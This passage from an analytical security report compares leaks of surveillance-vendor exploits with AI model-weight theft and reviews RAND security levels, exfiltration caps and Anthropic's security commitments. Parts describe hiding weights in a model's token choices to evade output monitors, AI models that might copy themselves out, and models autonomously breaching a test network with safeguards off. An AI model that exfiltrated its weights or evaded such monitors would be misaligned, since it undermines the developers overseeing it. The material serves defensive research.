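FireEye is the main exception, since it is not known to have been careless. Trenchant is a partial exception, because its air gap apparently kept outsiders away from its code.

### Why nobody can calculate a breach rate

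Seven of the eleven losses became public because someone published the files, and two more because the thief looked for a buyer. A state that steals a tool for its own use has no reason to do either. The table's one confirmed state theft from a company is public because FireEye chose to announce it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat RAND's estimate that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Most of those operations presumably have other targets, but one known case is a poor guide to how often states steal from such companies.

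The cases also exclude vendors that have never lost anything. Their precautions may have worked, or nobody may have tried to steal from them, but either way there is no court file or leaked archive to study.

To calculate a breach rate, we would also need a count of the companies at risk. The Atlantic Council has probably the best public list, with 561 entities in 46 countries that took part in the spyware market between 1992 and 2024. Dividing the seven vendors in the table by 561 gives about 1.2%, but this number means very little because the list also includes investors, suppliers, holding companies and individuals. Of the 130 entries added in the latest edition, 55 were individuals, 34 were investors and only four were vendors. If we guess that a tenth of the whole list are vendors, the same seven breaches give a rate of about 12%.

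The list also contains a different set of companies from the seven vendors. The researchers removed L3Harris, Trenchant's owner, because it did not fit their definition of an investor. The list covers software for remote access, so makers of phone-unlocking tools such as Cellebrite and Magnet may not belong on it.

Breaches affect which companies get onto the list. The Atlantic Council's researchers call it a sample, and they learned from Hacking Team's stolen files alone that two companies had acted as resellers. Feldstein and Kot say Hacking Team appears unusually often in their own inventory partly because its breach gave journalists so much material. Most public information concerns only a handful of vendors, according to DFRLab's *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024), the first edition of the Atlantic Council's study. A vendor that keeps its secrets well is therefore likely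 to be missing from both the list and the known breaches.

Weights may be less safe than the table implies because it is missing thefts by states, or safer because it is missing careful vendors. The missing state thefts probably matter more for a frontier developer, because states are the thieves best able to use what they take. The table can still show that a route is possible, since every confirmed route worked at least once against an organisation with good reason to guard against it.

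### A terabyte is slow to send and easy to carry

Developers often don't disclose the size of their frontier models, so this estimate assumes a trillion weights stored at one byte each, or one terabyte in total. Sending that much data over a connection of 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) a second would take about 22 hours. A thief who could send only one gigabyte a day without attracting attention would need 1,000 days.

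| What the thief takes | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of exploits (assumed size) | 10 megabytes | Under a second | About 14 minutes |
| What Fisher copied from Hacking Team on 6 June 2015 | 290 gigabytes | About 6 hours | 290 days |
| A trillion weights at one byte each | 1 terabyte | About 22 hours | 1,000 days |

Storing each weight in two bytes would double these times, and compressing each weight to half a byte would halve them. The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 was a compressed copy, so a thief may well accept some loss of quality.

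A limit on outgoing data that barely delays the theft of an exploit could therefore delay the theft of a model for years. Weights are also easier to protect because part of a model, even 80% of its weights, is generally useless without the rest, whereas each of the eight tools that Williams sold had its own price.

But a theft's size helps defenders detect it only if they are looking, and large thefts have gone unnoticed before. Cellebrite's hacker took about 900 gigabytes, nearly as much as the model in this example, and Harold Martin accumulated about 50 terabytes at home.

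Because of their size, weights are much safer than exploits from a thief who has to send them over a network, but hardly safer from one who can plug a drive into a machine that holds them. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. Isakov spent about five hours and 20 minutes copying NSO's files. An ordinary portable drive could copy a terabyte in that time, which takes about 52 megabytes a second.

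### Stolen weights can't be patched, but they age

The owner of a stolen exploit has one drastic remedy, which is to tell the software's maker about the flaw so it can be fixed. This also destroys the owner's product, and people running old software remain exposed. A developer whose weights are stolen has no equivalent remedy.

Theft of weights may also be harder to discover than theft of an exploit. An exploit has to run on someone else's device, where a security company can capture it, which is how Google found Coruna. A stolen model can run in a private data centre for years without touching anyone else's devices. Users recognised Mistral's leaked model from its answers, but only because the leaker had uploaded it publicly. Outsiders revealed most of the losses in the table, and they would have much less evidence if a state stole weights and kept them to itself.

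The developer benefits as a stolen model ages, because the thief has an exclusive ability only until an equally good model is available to download. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in 2025 that models with openly published weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking tasks, and later found narrower gaps. The Decoder's report on the institute's tests gives a lag of about four months in its headline and about seven months on a simulated attack against a company network.

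On those figures, stolen frontier weights would offer hacking abilities that no downloadable model would match for perhaps half a year. This makes a slow theft less attractive. A thief sending one gigabyte a day could have copied about nine tenths of the trillion-weight model in the 30 months before anyone alerted Trenchant, but downloadable models would have overtaken it long before then.

The lag may not stay this short. The institute warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. A thief might also want a model for something other than hacking. A group that needs only a few months for an attack won't care that the model is out of date a year later.

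Running the model also takes hardware. An exploit runs on a laptop, but a terabyte of weights fills the memory of 13 AI processors with 80 gigabytes each, before counting the memory the model needs while it runs. Fisher might have struggled to run a frontier model for long, though publishing it would have cost nothing. The hardware requirement makes weights safer from individuals, but it does little to stop the thieves who worry developers most, states and rival AI companies, because they already have the machines.

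### Methods that staff can remember

An engineer who leaves an AI company can remember the methods used to produce a model, but not its trillion weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights, which are techniques and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. They can be very valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models.

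Some of the most important insights are short. Participants in a RAND workshop said the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that insights lack the natural "size defense" of weights. They added six attack methods to RAND's earlier list because people can communicate insights. These include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, recruiting former employees and drawing an engineer into conversation.

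An exploit is more like a research insight than a set of weights, because both are small enough to remember and lose much of their value once somebody else finds them independently. Magnet's lawsuit could almost as easily concern a training method. The vendors' losses are therefore a better guide to how AI companies will lose research secrets than to how they will lose weights. The known incidents at OpenAI and Google fit this, since the hacker at OpenAI and Linwei Ding at Google both took technical information rather than models.

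An insight is harder to use than stolen weights, however. A training recipe helps only someone with the computers, data and engineers to follow it, while a thief who has the computers can run stolen weights at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers. Someone who stole this method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every later model they trained. Stealing weights can also give a thief some of the methods used to make them.

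RAND's 20 experts ranked human intelligence, such as recruiting or coaxing employees, as the most serious threat to insights. The ranking is their opinion rather than a count of thefts, but the insider cases in the table give it some support. Weights are safer than exploits because nobody can memorise them, but the company's lead is no safer, because a competitor with the methods and enough money can train its own weights.

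### Money, staff and enemies

The leading AI developers are far richer than any surveillance vendor. Training Gemini Ultra, now an old model, reportedly cost Google nearly $200 million, about a fifth of what NSO was worth in 2018. Hacking Team had nobody whose job was to update software. An AI company can easily afford to hire someone for that, and it could also afford an investigation as large as FireEye's. Money makes weights safer if the company spends it on this kind of work. The CIA and the NSA also had plenty of money, but they left basic security work undone.

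Larger companies also have to trust more people. NSO had about 500 employees, while Ding's lawyers said that thousands of people at Google could open the documents he took. Extending Nevo's calculation from 50 employees to 1,000 shows that a company would have to be 99.9% sure of each person who can read the weights to get roughly the same 36% chance that nobody steals them. Few companies could be that sure of a thousand people, so a large staff makes weights less safe unless the company limits how many people have access.

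Serving the public gives attackers more ways in. Hacking Team sold to governments and exposed only a handful of systems to the internet, but an AI company runs websites, apps and support forums for anyone who signs up. The three researchers who reached OpenAI's private code in July 2026 started at one of those forums.

AI companies also have different enemies. Fisher and Cellebrite's hacker objected to surveillance and wanted to expose it. Someone who thinks AI models are too dangerous has little reason to publish one, though someone who wants models to be freely available might, as the first LLaMA leak suggests. So activists may be a smaller threat to weights than they were to spyware.

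States probably have a stronger motive to steal weights than to steal exploits. A government that wants an exploit can usually buy one from a vendor or broker, and dozens have done so. The weights of the best American models aren't for sale. A government can pay for access to a model or train its own on the outputs, but it has to steal the weights to get the model itself. This motive makes weights less safe than exploits, and the attackers who have it are at the top of RAND's scale.

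An insider who wants money may find weights harder to sell than phone exploits. Williams could look up what Operation Zero was offering for exploits, but no comparable public price list seems to exist for weights. A thief might have to approach strangers, as Isakov did, and risk one of them telling the company. This offers fairly little protection, because a buyer can also approach the insider, as a Chinese start-up did when it offered Ding a senior post while he was still copying Google's files.

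### AI as a cheaper attacker

Most of the break-ins in the table required skilled people and weeks or months of work. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken without human help into a hardened cyber range, a simulated company network built for practising attacks. The institute spent five months on the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weak path for the models to find.

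Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No model had finished even the institute's easier range, a small and weakly defended network, until April, when Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts.

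The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A customer using the public version could not simply repeat the result against a real company.

A network where no one reacts to the intruder is unrealistic for a well-run AI company, but it fairly describes several real victims, so the missing security team is less reassuring than it looks.

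Tests on real products show clearer limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured how well that model finds unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "elite". Weights behind defences as hard to break as those in the elite category would have been safer from GPT-6 Astra than the simulated network was.

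The costs still matter for RAND's classes of attacker, which it defined in 2024 partly by budget. An OC1 amateur has up to $1,000, enough for five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost, and an OC2 hacker's $10,000 would pay for 59. Money no longer holds such people back, but they lack a model this strong with its safeguards removed, which a thief of frontier weights could make. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also describes one AI model exploiting the progress a different model had made in an earlier attack, so an unrepaired break-in could make the next one cheaper.

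Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, by September, real attacks had not yet increased in step with these abilities. Software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates. Dave Chismon of the NCSC warns in the same article that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The article also describes AI models that reached real systems during tests over the summer, mostly by basic means similar to Fisher's, such as exposed passwords.

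AI helps outsiders more than insiders. Williams needed no help to copy files he was entitled to open. A future list of thefts might therefore include more break-ins than this one, and weights are less safe as a result. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed and scale without fundamentally changing their goals.

Defenders can use the same models, and AI developers have their own strongest models before anyone else. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using frontier models to search a copy of its own research platform for flaws, and found a configuration error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The error in OpenAI's login system was similar.

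## Which measures would have stopped these losses

Ordinary security measures would have stopped some of these thefts. A company at SL1, the lowest of RAND's security levels, should update its devices within two weeks, or within a month where that is difficult. If the flaw in Hacking Team's old VPN appliance was Shellshock, it had been public for about eight months when Fisher broke in, and an SL1 company would have fixed it. But most of the thieves whose names are known were insiders, and updates would not have stopped them.

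RAND lists the measures it thinks a company needs at each level and offers them as benchmarks, not as a formal standard. A dash means that RAND adds no major measures to those for the levels below.

| Protection | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | On servers only, never on laptops | In a few central places | On physically separate machines | On an isolated network or in tamper-proof hardware |
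| Approval | – | Two people for sensitive code, several for a full copy | At least 24 hours' delay for changes to code around the weights | Several people for any data that leaves the isolated network |
| Portable devices | – | USB ports off for unapproved devices | No devices near the weights | Frequent inspections for hidden devices |
| Outgoing data | – | Under 1% of the weights a year where staff run their own code | About 5% a year over all connections, enforced by hardware | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
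| Logs | Nobody can edit them | Software and staff watch for anomalies | Hardware protects them | – |
| Staff checks | – | Screening every six months for people with access | Integrity tests and a reliability programme | Bodyguards for people with access |
| Outside tests | External review | Elite team with staff credentials | Team with experience of foreign intelligence services | – |
| Independent layers | – | Two | Four | Eight |

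An independent layer is one that should still protect the weights if every other layer has failed.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

A thief can choose whichever copy has the weakest protection, which at Hacking Team, Cellebrite and the CIA was a backup. SL2 lets researchers copy weights to another company server that meets the same rules. SL3 requires the company to keep the weights in a few central places, on machines that aren't used for less secure work, and to give no outside service access to them. This rule would have prevented the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, but only by stopping both companies from sharing the models.

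RAND also limits how many people can access the weights at SL3. At most 100 may run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. In Nevo's example, the chance that nobody steals the weights would rise from 36% to about 67% if access were cut from 50 people to 20.

An access list based on need would probably have kept Isakov out of much of NSO's source code, because his job did not require it. It would have kept Williams out only if somebody at Trenchant had been willing to refuse him access, and he was the general manager.

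Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

### Using the weights without reading them

Most staff need to run a model, train it further or study it, and few of them need to open the file. SL3 therefore puts an interface between people and the weights. RAND describes three versions:

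- Staff use only functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer.
- Staff run any code they like on the machine that holds the weights, but the machine sends back very little data.
- Staff work freely in a room with no outside connections, and no storage device enters or leaves.

Of these thefts, NSO's is the best fit for a system that lets staff use code on a server without being able to copy it, because its testing team could have sent tests to the server and received the results. Exploit developers are harder to restrict this way because they have to read the code they write, so this protection suits weights better than exploits.

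The reviewed functions can still leak the weights if the reviewers miss an indirect way to copy them. RAND gives the example of a function that looks harmless because it returns only one weight at a time, but somebody could run it enough times to collect them all.

The second version depends on the size of the allowance. RAND suggests one gigabyte a month for each researcher and about 50 accounts. One person would then need 83 years to take a one-terabyte model, but 50 people working together, or an intruder who controlled all their accounts, would need 20 months. RAND also advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its file size, since thieves can compress weights. On that assumption, taking the model through all 50 accounts would take two months.

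### Two-person control

At SL3, two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each full copy of the weights. Williams and Schulte both copied files alone, so each would have needed an accomplice or a way around the approval step.

Approval requirements can often be bypassed. RAND warns about features that let a user force a change through, and about other systems that open the same files without requiring approval. Schulte's open administrator session was a similar gap.

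An intruder who controls two employees' computers can make a request from one and approve it from the other. SL4 therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code around the weights take effect, so other people have time to see them and object. The delay helps little if nobody reads the requests, or if the person who should object works for the person asking.

### Bans on drives and personal devices

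Under SL3, USB ports must reject unapproved devices. NSO already had much the same protection, but Isakov disabled it. The rule would have stopped him only if NSO had also prevented him from changing the settings or noticed when he did.

SL4 relies less on software. The company removes or glues shut the USB ports on machines that hold weights, and bans phones, laptops and drives from the area. Isakov would then have had to smuggle in a device and open the machine to connect it.

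Guards still have to find the device, and storage keeps getting smaller. RAND expects it to become harder to verify that people aren't carrying digital equipment. Repair staff also pose a difficulty because they have a legitimate reason to open machines and carry parts.

### Caps on outgoing data

SL4 limits how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, for example by connecting them through cables that cannot carry more. Such a cap still works when an intruder controls every computer behind it. RAND suggests a cap of about 5% of the weights' size per year, which is 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. Fisher, who copied 290 gigabytes from Hacking Team in one day, would have needed nearly six years at that rate.

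(SL3's limit of 1% looks stricter but covers only the interface where staff run their own code. The SL4 cap covers every connection.)

A cap on outbound data has to cover every route. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* includes covert channels and the separate networks that administrators use to manage machines among the ways weights could leave a data centre. RAND also warns that stealing a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities in some designs, which divide the model into specialised parts.

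The biggest difficulty with capping outbound data is that an AI service has to send answers to its customers. A cap of fifty gigabytes a year would allow about 137 megabytes a day, while AI services often send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. A company could split that traffic among many sets of machines, each with its own cap, but each set would hold another copy of the weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

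### Checking answers for hidden weights

If a company can't cap its answers that tightly, it can check them for hidden data. An intruder who controls the machine running a model could hide pieces of the weights in the model's choice of words, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit this and presents it as a step from SL3 to SL4 and a basis for SL5.

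A model chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. If the company records the seed, a second, trusted machine can replay the request and work out which token the model should have chosen. Even uncompromised machines occasionally disagree because they round numbers differently, but in the experiments this left more than one valid choice for only about 2% of tokens. An intruder who wants to avoid detection has to hide the data in those choices.

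Rinberg and colleagues calculated that less than 0.5% of the traffic's information capacity remained usable for theft on a model with 30 billion weights, the largest they tested. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. That is slightly longer than the roughly six months downloadable models have recently taken to catch up, but a thief who accepted a version compressed to half the size would need only about 100 days.

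The check takes fairly little compute, because the second machine needs to check only a random sample of answers and can process each finished answer in one pass, which is several times faster than writing it. But the calculation assumes that the intruder has no other way to get the weights out, cannot tamper with the records or the checking machine, and cannot predict which answers the company will check. The false-alarm rate is also unclear, since the paper gives it as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

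In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) turned the 2025 method of Rinberg and colleagues into a simple alarm that went off at the first token it classed as dangerous. Given enough answers, it raised false alarms on nearly all normal traffic. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this result tested one possible rule, not their limit on leakage. The new monitor collects weak evidence over many answers. It raised no false alarms in the tests and quickly caught the less informed of two simulated attackers, but it failed to detect some slow leaks by the better-informed one within 250 answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that limiting an attacker to leaks this slow could delay the theft of a whole model, but that such leaks could still carry a small secret, such as a password.

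### Confidential computing

Companies normally encrypt stored weights but have to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator or intruder can then read them from memory. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the processor. The decryption key never leaves that part, which runs only code that the company has reviewed and signed. The hardware can prove which code it is running before anyone sends it data.

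Schulte and Williams both relied on privileged access. With confidential computing, an administrator who copied the memory or the disk would get encrypted data. RAND recommends confidential computing at SL4, and its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it is important, although in 2024 it was not ready for large-scale use on AI processors.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the security features of current AI chips in March 2026 and found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell processors depended for part of their protection on a secure area in the computer's main processor. Manufacturers also excluded physical attacks from what their chips are meant to withstand. And a thief might combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal separately. New security features take years to design into a chip, so AI companies have to ask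 for them long before they need them.

### Logs that administrators cannot alter

Schulte deleted hundreds of log files. SL2 already requires storage that accepts new log entries but does not let anyone edit old ones. Such storage would not have stopped the copying, but it would have helped the CIA determine what was missing.

At SL4, the logs travel to a separate network through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. An administrator on the first network then has no connection for changing them.

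Williams may have needed only to read the logs, not alter them. SL4 includes several monitoring systems that most employees cannot see or read about in any document available to them. To stop an insider like Williams, a company would have to hide some of these systems from its general manager too.

Somebody also has to look at the logs, which Google did late in Ding's case. SL4 includes an alert for any activity outside a small set of known uses, but a manager's routine access may never trigger one. A decoy can help here. RAND suggests placing a fake copy of the weights where no employee has a reason to go, so that any attempt to open it raises an alarm, though many of its experts thought decoys were ineffective.

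### Vetting, departures and inquiries

RAND recommends background checks for all employees from SL3 upward, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights. It cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of the cases, other people had noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest, as they had with Schulte. In the other 60% or so, colleagues apparently had nothing to report, and screening may miss such people too.

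SL4 adds a programme modelled on the one for American staff who handle nuclear weapons, and occasional integrity tests. RAND says that it is unclear how well these tests predict behaviour, but that some kinds have deterred misconduct.

Departure procedures work best when access expires by default. SL3 requires everyone to renew their permissions periodically, so a company can let an employee's access lapse before a dismissal meeting. The company also has to close the employee's open sessions, as Schulte's case shows. Neither step recovers files the employee has already copied.

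A company needs a way to investigate its most senior people. At SL4, employees know how to report suspicions outside the company, for example to the FBI if a senior official is involved. Trenchant also needed an outside investigator, whom its owner, L3Harris, could have appointed. An AI company without a parent company could have its board or an outside firm investigate. However, either might depend on executives for information, and an outside firm would have to see some of the company's secrets.

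### Outside teams hired to attempt a theft

A team hired to test security would probably have found the connection between Hacking Team's two networks and the shared administrator passwords on the CIA's development network, which had passed its security certification.

At SL3, the red team is highly skilled and well funded. It gets the system's design, its code and an employee's credentials, so it can test what an insider could do. At SL4, the team also has experience with foreign intelligence services. The company's own staff try to get data out of the protected machines, and an automated program on those machines repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact the internet, which would show that the isolation had failed if it ever succeeded.

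Such tests find flaws only in the systems the company lets the team attack, and OpenAI's bug-hunting programme had excluded the forum where the three researchers started. The company must also fix those flaws, which the NSA was slow to do after its 2016 audit.

### The Trenchant theft against SL3 and SL4

Suppose Williams had been the general manager of an AI company and wanted to sell a one-terabyte model over the same 38 months.

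| What Williams did | At SL3 | At SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Used rights that opened every file | He can use the weights only through an approved interface. | Administrator rights show him only encrypted weights. |
| Copied files alone | A full copy needs several approvals. On his own he can take 1 gigabyte a month, or 38 gigabytes in all. | An approved copy is encrypted. All connections together carry about 16% of the model's size in 38 months. |
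| Attached a portable drive | The port rejects it unless he gets the drive approved. | The port is sealed, and neither he nor he and one accomplice can enter without further approval. |
| Read the logs | He can't edit them but may be able to read them. | A separate network holds them, and he may not know about some of the monitoring. |
| Oversaw the inquiry | Employees report their concerns to the company's leaders, who include him. | Employees know they can go to the FBI. |
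| Kept selling tools | Each new model needs another set of approvals. | The same applies, and each copy is encrypted. |

SL3 would probably have stopped Trenchant's general manager if the company had applied it to him. Its weakest points are the inquiry and the approvals, which he might have obtained from people who worked for him. Trenchant already had an air gap, which RAND requires for most uses of weights only at SL5, but one person could bypass most of the company's other protections. A company that exempted its general manager from SL3 would have the same problem.

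SL4 depends less on people being willing to refuse him. Under SL4, he would have had to defeat the hardware or recruit several colleagues, and anyone he approached could have reported him.

The exploits he actually stole would have been harder to protect. If a set of exploits takes up 10 megabytes, copying it out would have used only 1% of his monthly allowance. Two-person control and the ban on devices would have been the main obstacles, but neither would have stopped him from rebuilding a tool from memory.

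### What SL5 adds

Under RAND's version of SL5, armed guards protect the weights at all times and nobody works alone with the weights. Companies write their own software or get it from an extremely reliable source, which would have made FireEye's loss through a supplier's update less likely. There is no key recovery system for a thief to abuse, so if the people in charge lose an encryption key, they also lose the data.

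The monthly cap on data leaving the isolated network is 50 gigabytes. At that rate, 60% of a one-terabyte model could leave in a year, so the cap alone offers limited protection. Several people must also approve every transfer, and each storage device can hold at most a hundredth of the weights.

For models that serve customers, RAND proposes sealed hardware that can run and fine-tune the model but has no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

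The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies, has begun to turn the idea into detailed requirements. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, mainly covers buildings, chips and other things companies have to plan years ahead.

The draft puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas inside a larger air-gapped network. Each enclave sits at a single site and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and larger transfers travel on encrypted physical media. At least one specially vetted custodian must take part in approving any operation on the weights.

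These caps depend on a model being much larger than its useful output. A model that does research may write a lot, so the draft suggests removing its written reasoning or summarising its results before they leave the enclave. The draft also treats AI models as possible insiders that might try to copy themselves out, but leaves specific measures against this to later versions.

### Slower research

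Many common tools for debugging models or studying how they work need full access to the weights, so using them breaks the rules from SL3 onward. Inside the enclaves, the SL5 draft also bans interactive coding, in which researchers try something, look at the result and change it. The draft could make training one model across several sites impractical, because the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data on physical media.

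Thiergart (2025), who was leading the task force at the time, said in the talk *Security* that compartmentalising information as strictly as American intelligence programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that engineers would refuse to move to remote data centres.

Companies would also have to pay for security staff. RAND recommends at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, at SL3, and about 100 people at SL4. Leading AI companies can pay for these staff more easily than they can give up their researchers' time. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration.

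### Burdens on staff

The SL5 draft sorts every job into five tiers. All employees fill in a long background form based on the one used for US security clearances. From the third tier up, they report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth they also give notice of travel, and in the fifth they accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. The company monitors people more closely at each higher tier and may combine technical records with personnel files. The US government guidance the draft builds on warns that using personnel files this way can raise serious privacy concerns.

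Some of this monitoring could cause the resentment it is meant to detect. It could also unfairly burden foreign employees, who have more foreign contacts and more reasons to travel. Thiergart said that a very high proportion of AI companies' technical staff are not US citizens and that the industry cannot replace them.

Closer screening can be less frequent. The draft calls for repeating background checks on the most trusted staff every 13 months, while RAND's SL3 calls for screening people with access every six months. The draft relies more on continuous monitoring between checks.

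### Dependence on governments

Private companies can't see intelligence files, so they may miss an applicant's connection to a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting system as the strongest that private companies can feasibly use, but leave open whether it is enough for SL5. American security clearances would give companies better information, but Thiergart considers the process too slow for the AI industry. Some of the best network encryption equipment is available only to governments and their contractors.

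Government help is still at an early stage. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. The American standards agency NIST has released a first public draft on securing AI data centres, according to the legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Companies may also hesitate to give a government so much influence over their staff and buildings.

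### Can a model in daily use be safe from a state?

RAND wrote in 2024 that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and its experts disagreed about whether anything could.

The SL5 draft avoids part of this problem by allowing no outside connections. It is designed mainly for a company that uses its best models internally to automate AI research. Thiergart asked in the 2025 talk whether a company could keep serving a model at SL5.

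RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* offers a partial answer, a design for running models behind one-way links and mathematically verified connections. RAND says companies could build it with proven technology, but the design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. A public chatbot needs far more connections and frequent changes, so its developer would probably have to accept weaker protection or keep its most sensitive model off the market.

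## The security levels AI companies claim

No official body checks whether companies meet RAND's security levels. AI companies usually rate how well they protect their own weights, often on their own scales. No leading developer is known to claim it could stop a capable state that made stealing its weights a priority. The companies differ in which lesser attackers they say they can stop, and in how precisely they say it.

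### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. The policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards have two parts, one against misuse of a model and one against theft of its weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, May 2025) announced the first use of ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4.

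The security part covers attacks by activists, criminal groups, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but not attacks by states that combine methods in new ways.

Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but treat insiders differently. A system at SL3 can likely stop insiders. On 14 May 2025, in a change it called minor, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the threats the ASL-3 security standard covers. Before that, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

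The change was larger than it looks because of how Anthropic defines "sophisticated". A sophisticated insider is anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill or preparation. All other insiders are "basic", and they are the only insiders the standard covers.

Anthropic has measures against the people it excludes, but the exclusion means it does not promise that these measures will be enough. In October 2024 it published a non-binding list of planned ASL-3 controls, including temporary access, approval by several people, an insider threat programme and fake weights as decoys.

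It may also exclude people who don't work for Anthropic. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that corporate espionage teams at Amazon and Google could extract Claude's weights from their own data centres without much difficulty, though at great risk to the companies' business and reputation. Since Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies, the critic concluded that it was violating its own policy. Anthropic could answer that cloud staff with access to the machines are sophisticated insiders. That would settle the question of compliance, but those staff could still take the weights.

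### From commitments to goals

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version makes recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the recommendations call for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refer to RAND's SL4. An AI company that followed them would have to defend against someone in Williams's position at Trenchant.

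Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of security goals for its own work, which it describes as "not hard commitments". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic says falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company. One goal is to make most of the improvements on an internal list by July 2027. Anthropic describes this as a broad effort to harden its systems, because security depends on the weakest part.

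Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres in October 2026, as it was building more of its own. It had also built a prototype that checks whether a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. Anthropic says the prototype is meant to protect the integrity of the output. Rinberg and colleagues proposed a check that uses a similar comparison to guard against data hidden in answers.

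### The August 2026 risk report

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) summarises the appendix on weight security in Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026. The protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, activists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of zero-days are out of scope. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop such attackers. It is well placed to judge its own security but can only infer that of its competitors.

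The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to weights. People with privileged cloud access must also log in again every hour. A similar rule at the CIA could have ended the session that Schulte kept open.

But Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, and the public version doesn't show which six. A reader can't tell, for example, whether some staff can bypass the two-person rule. The redaction is reasonable because publishing the caveats would help attackers, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how well the controls work.

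The appendix also gives three reasons why protecting weights will become harder:

- Anthropic is using more computing providers, and some have better security than others.
- AI improves attackers' abilities faster than defences mature.
- Companies are closing the other ways to get at a model's abilities, through stricter customer checks and defences against distillation, which makes theft more attractive by comparison.

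The third reason suggests a drawback to the measures against distillation that agencies recommended in September. If the measures work, some of the firms that now collect models' answers may have more reason to look for someone who can copy the weights.

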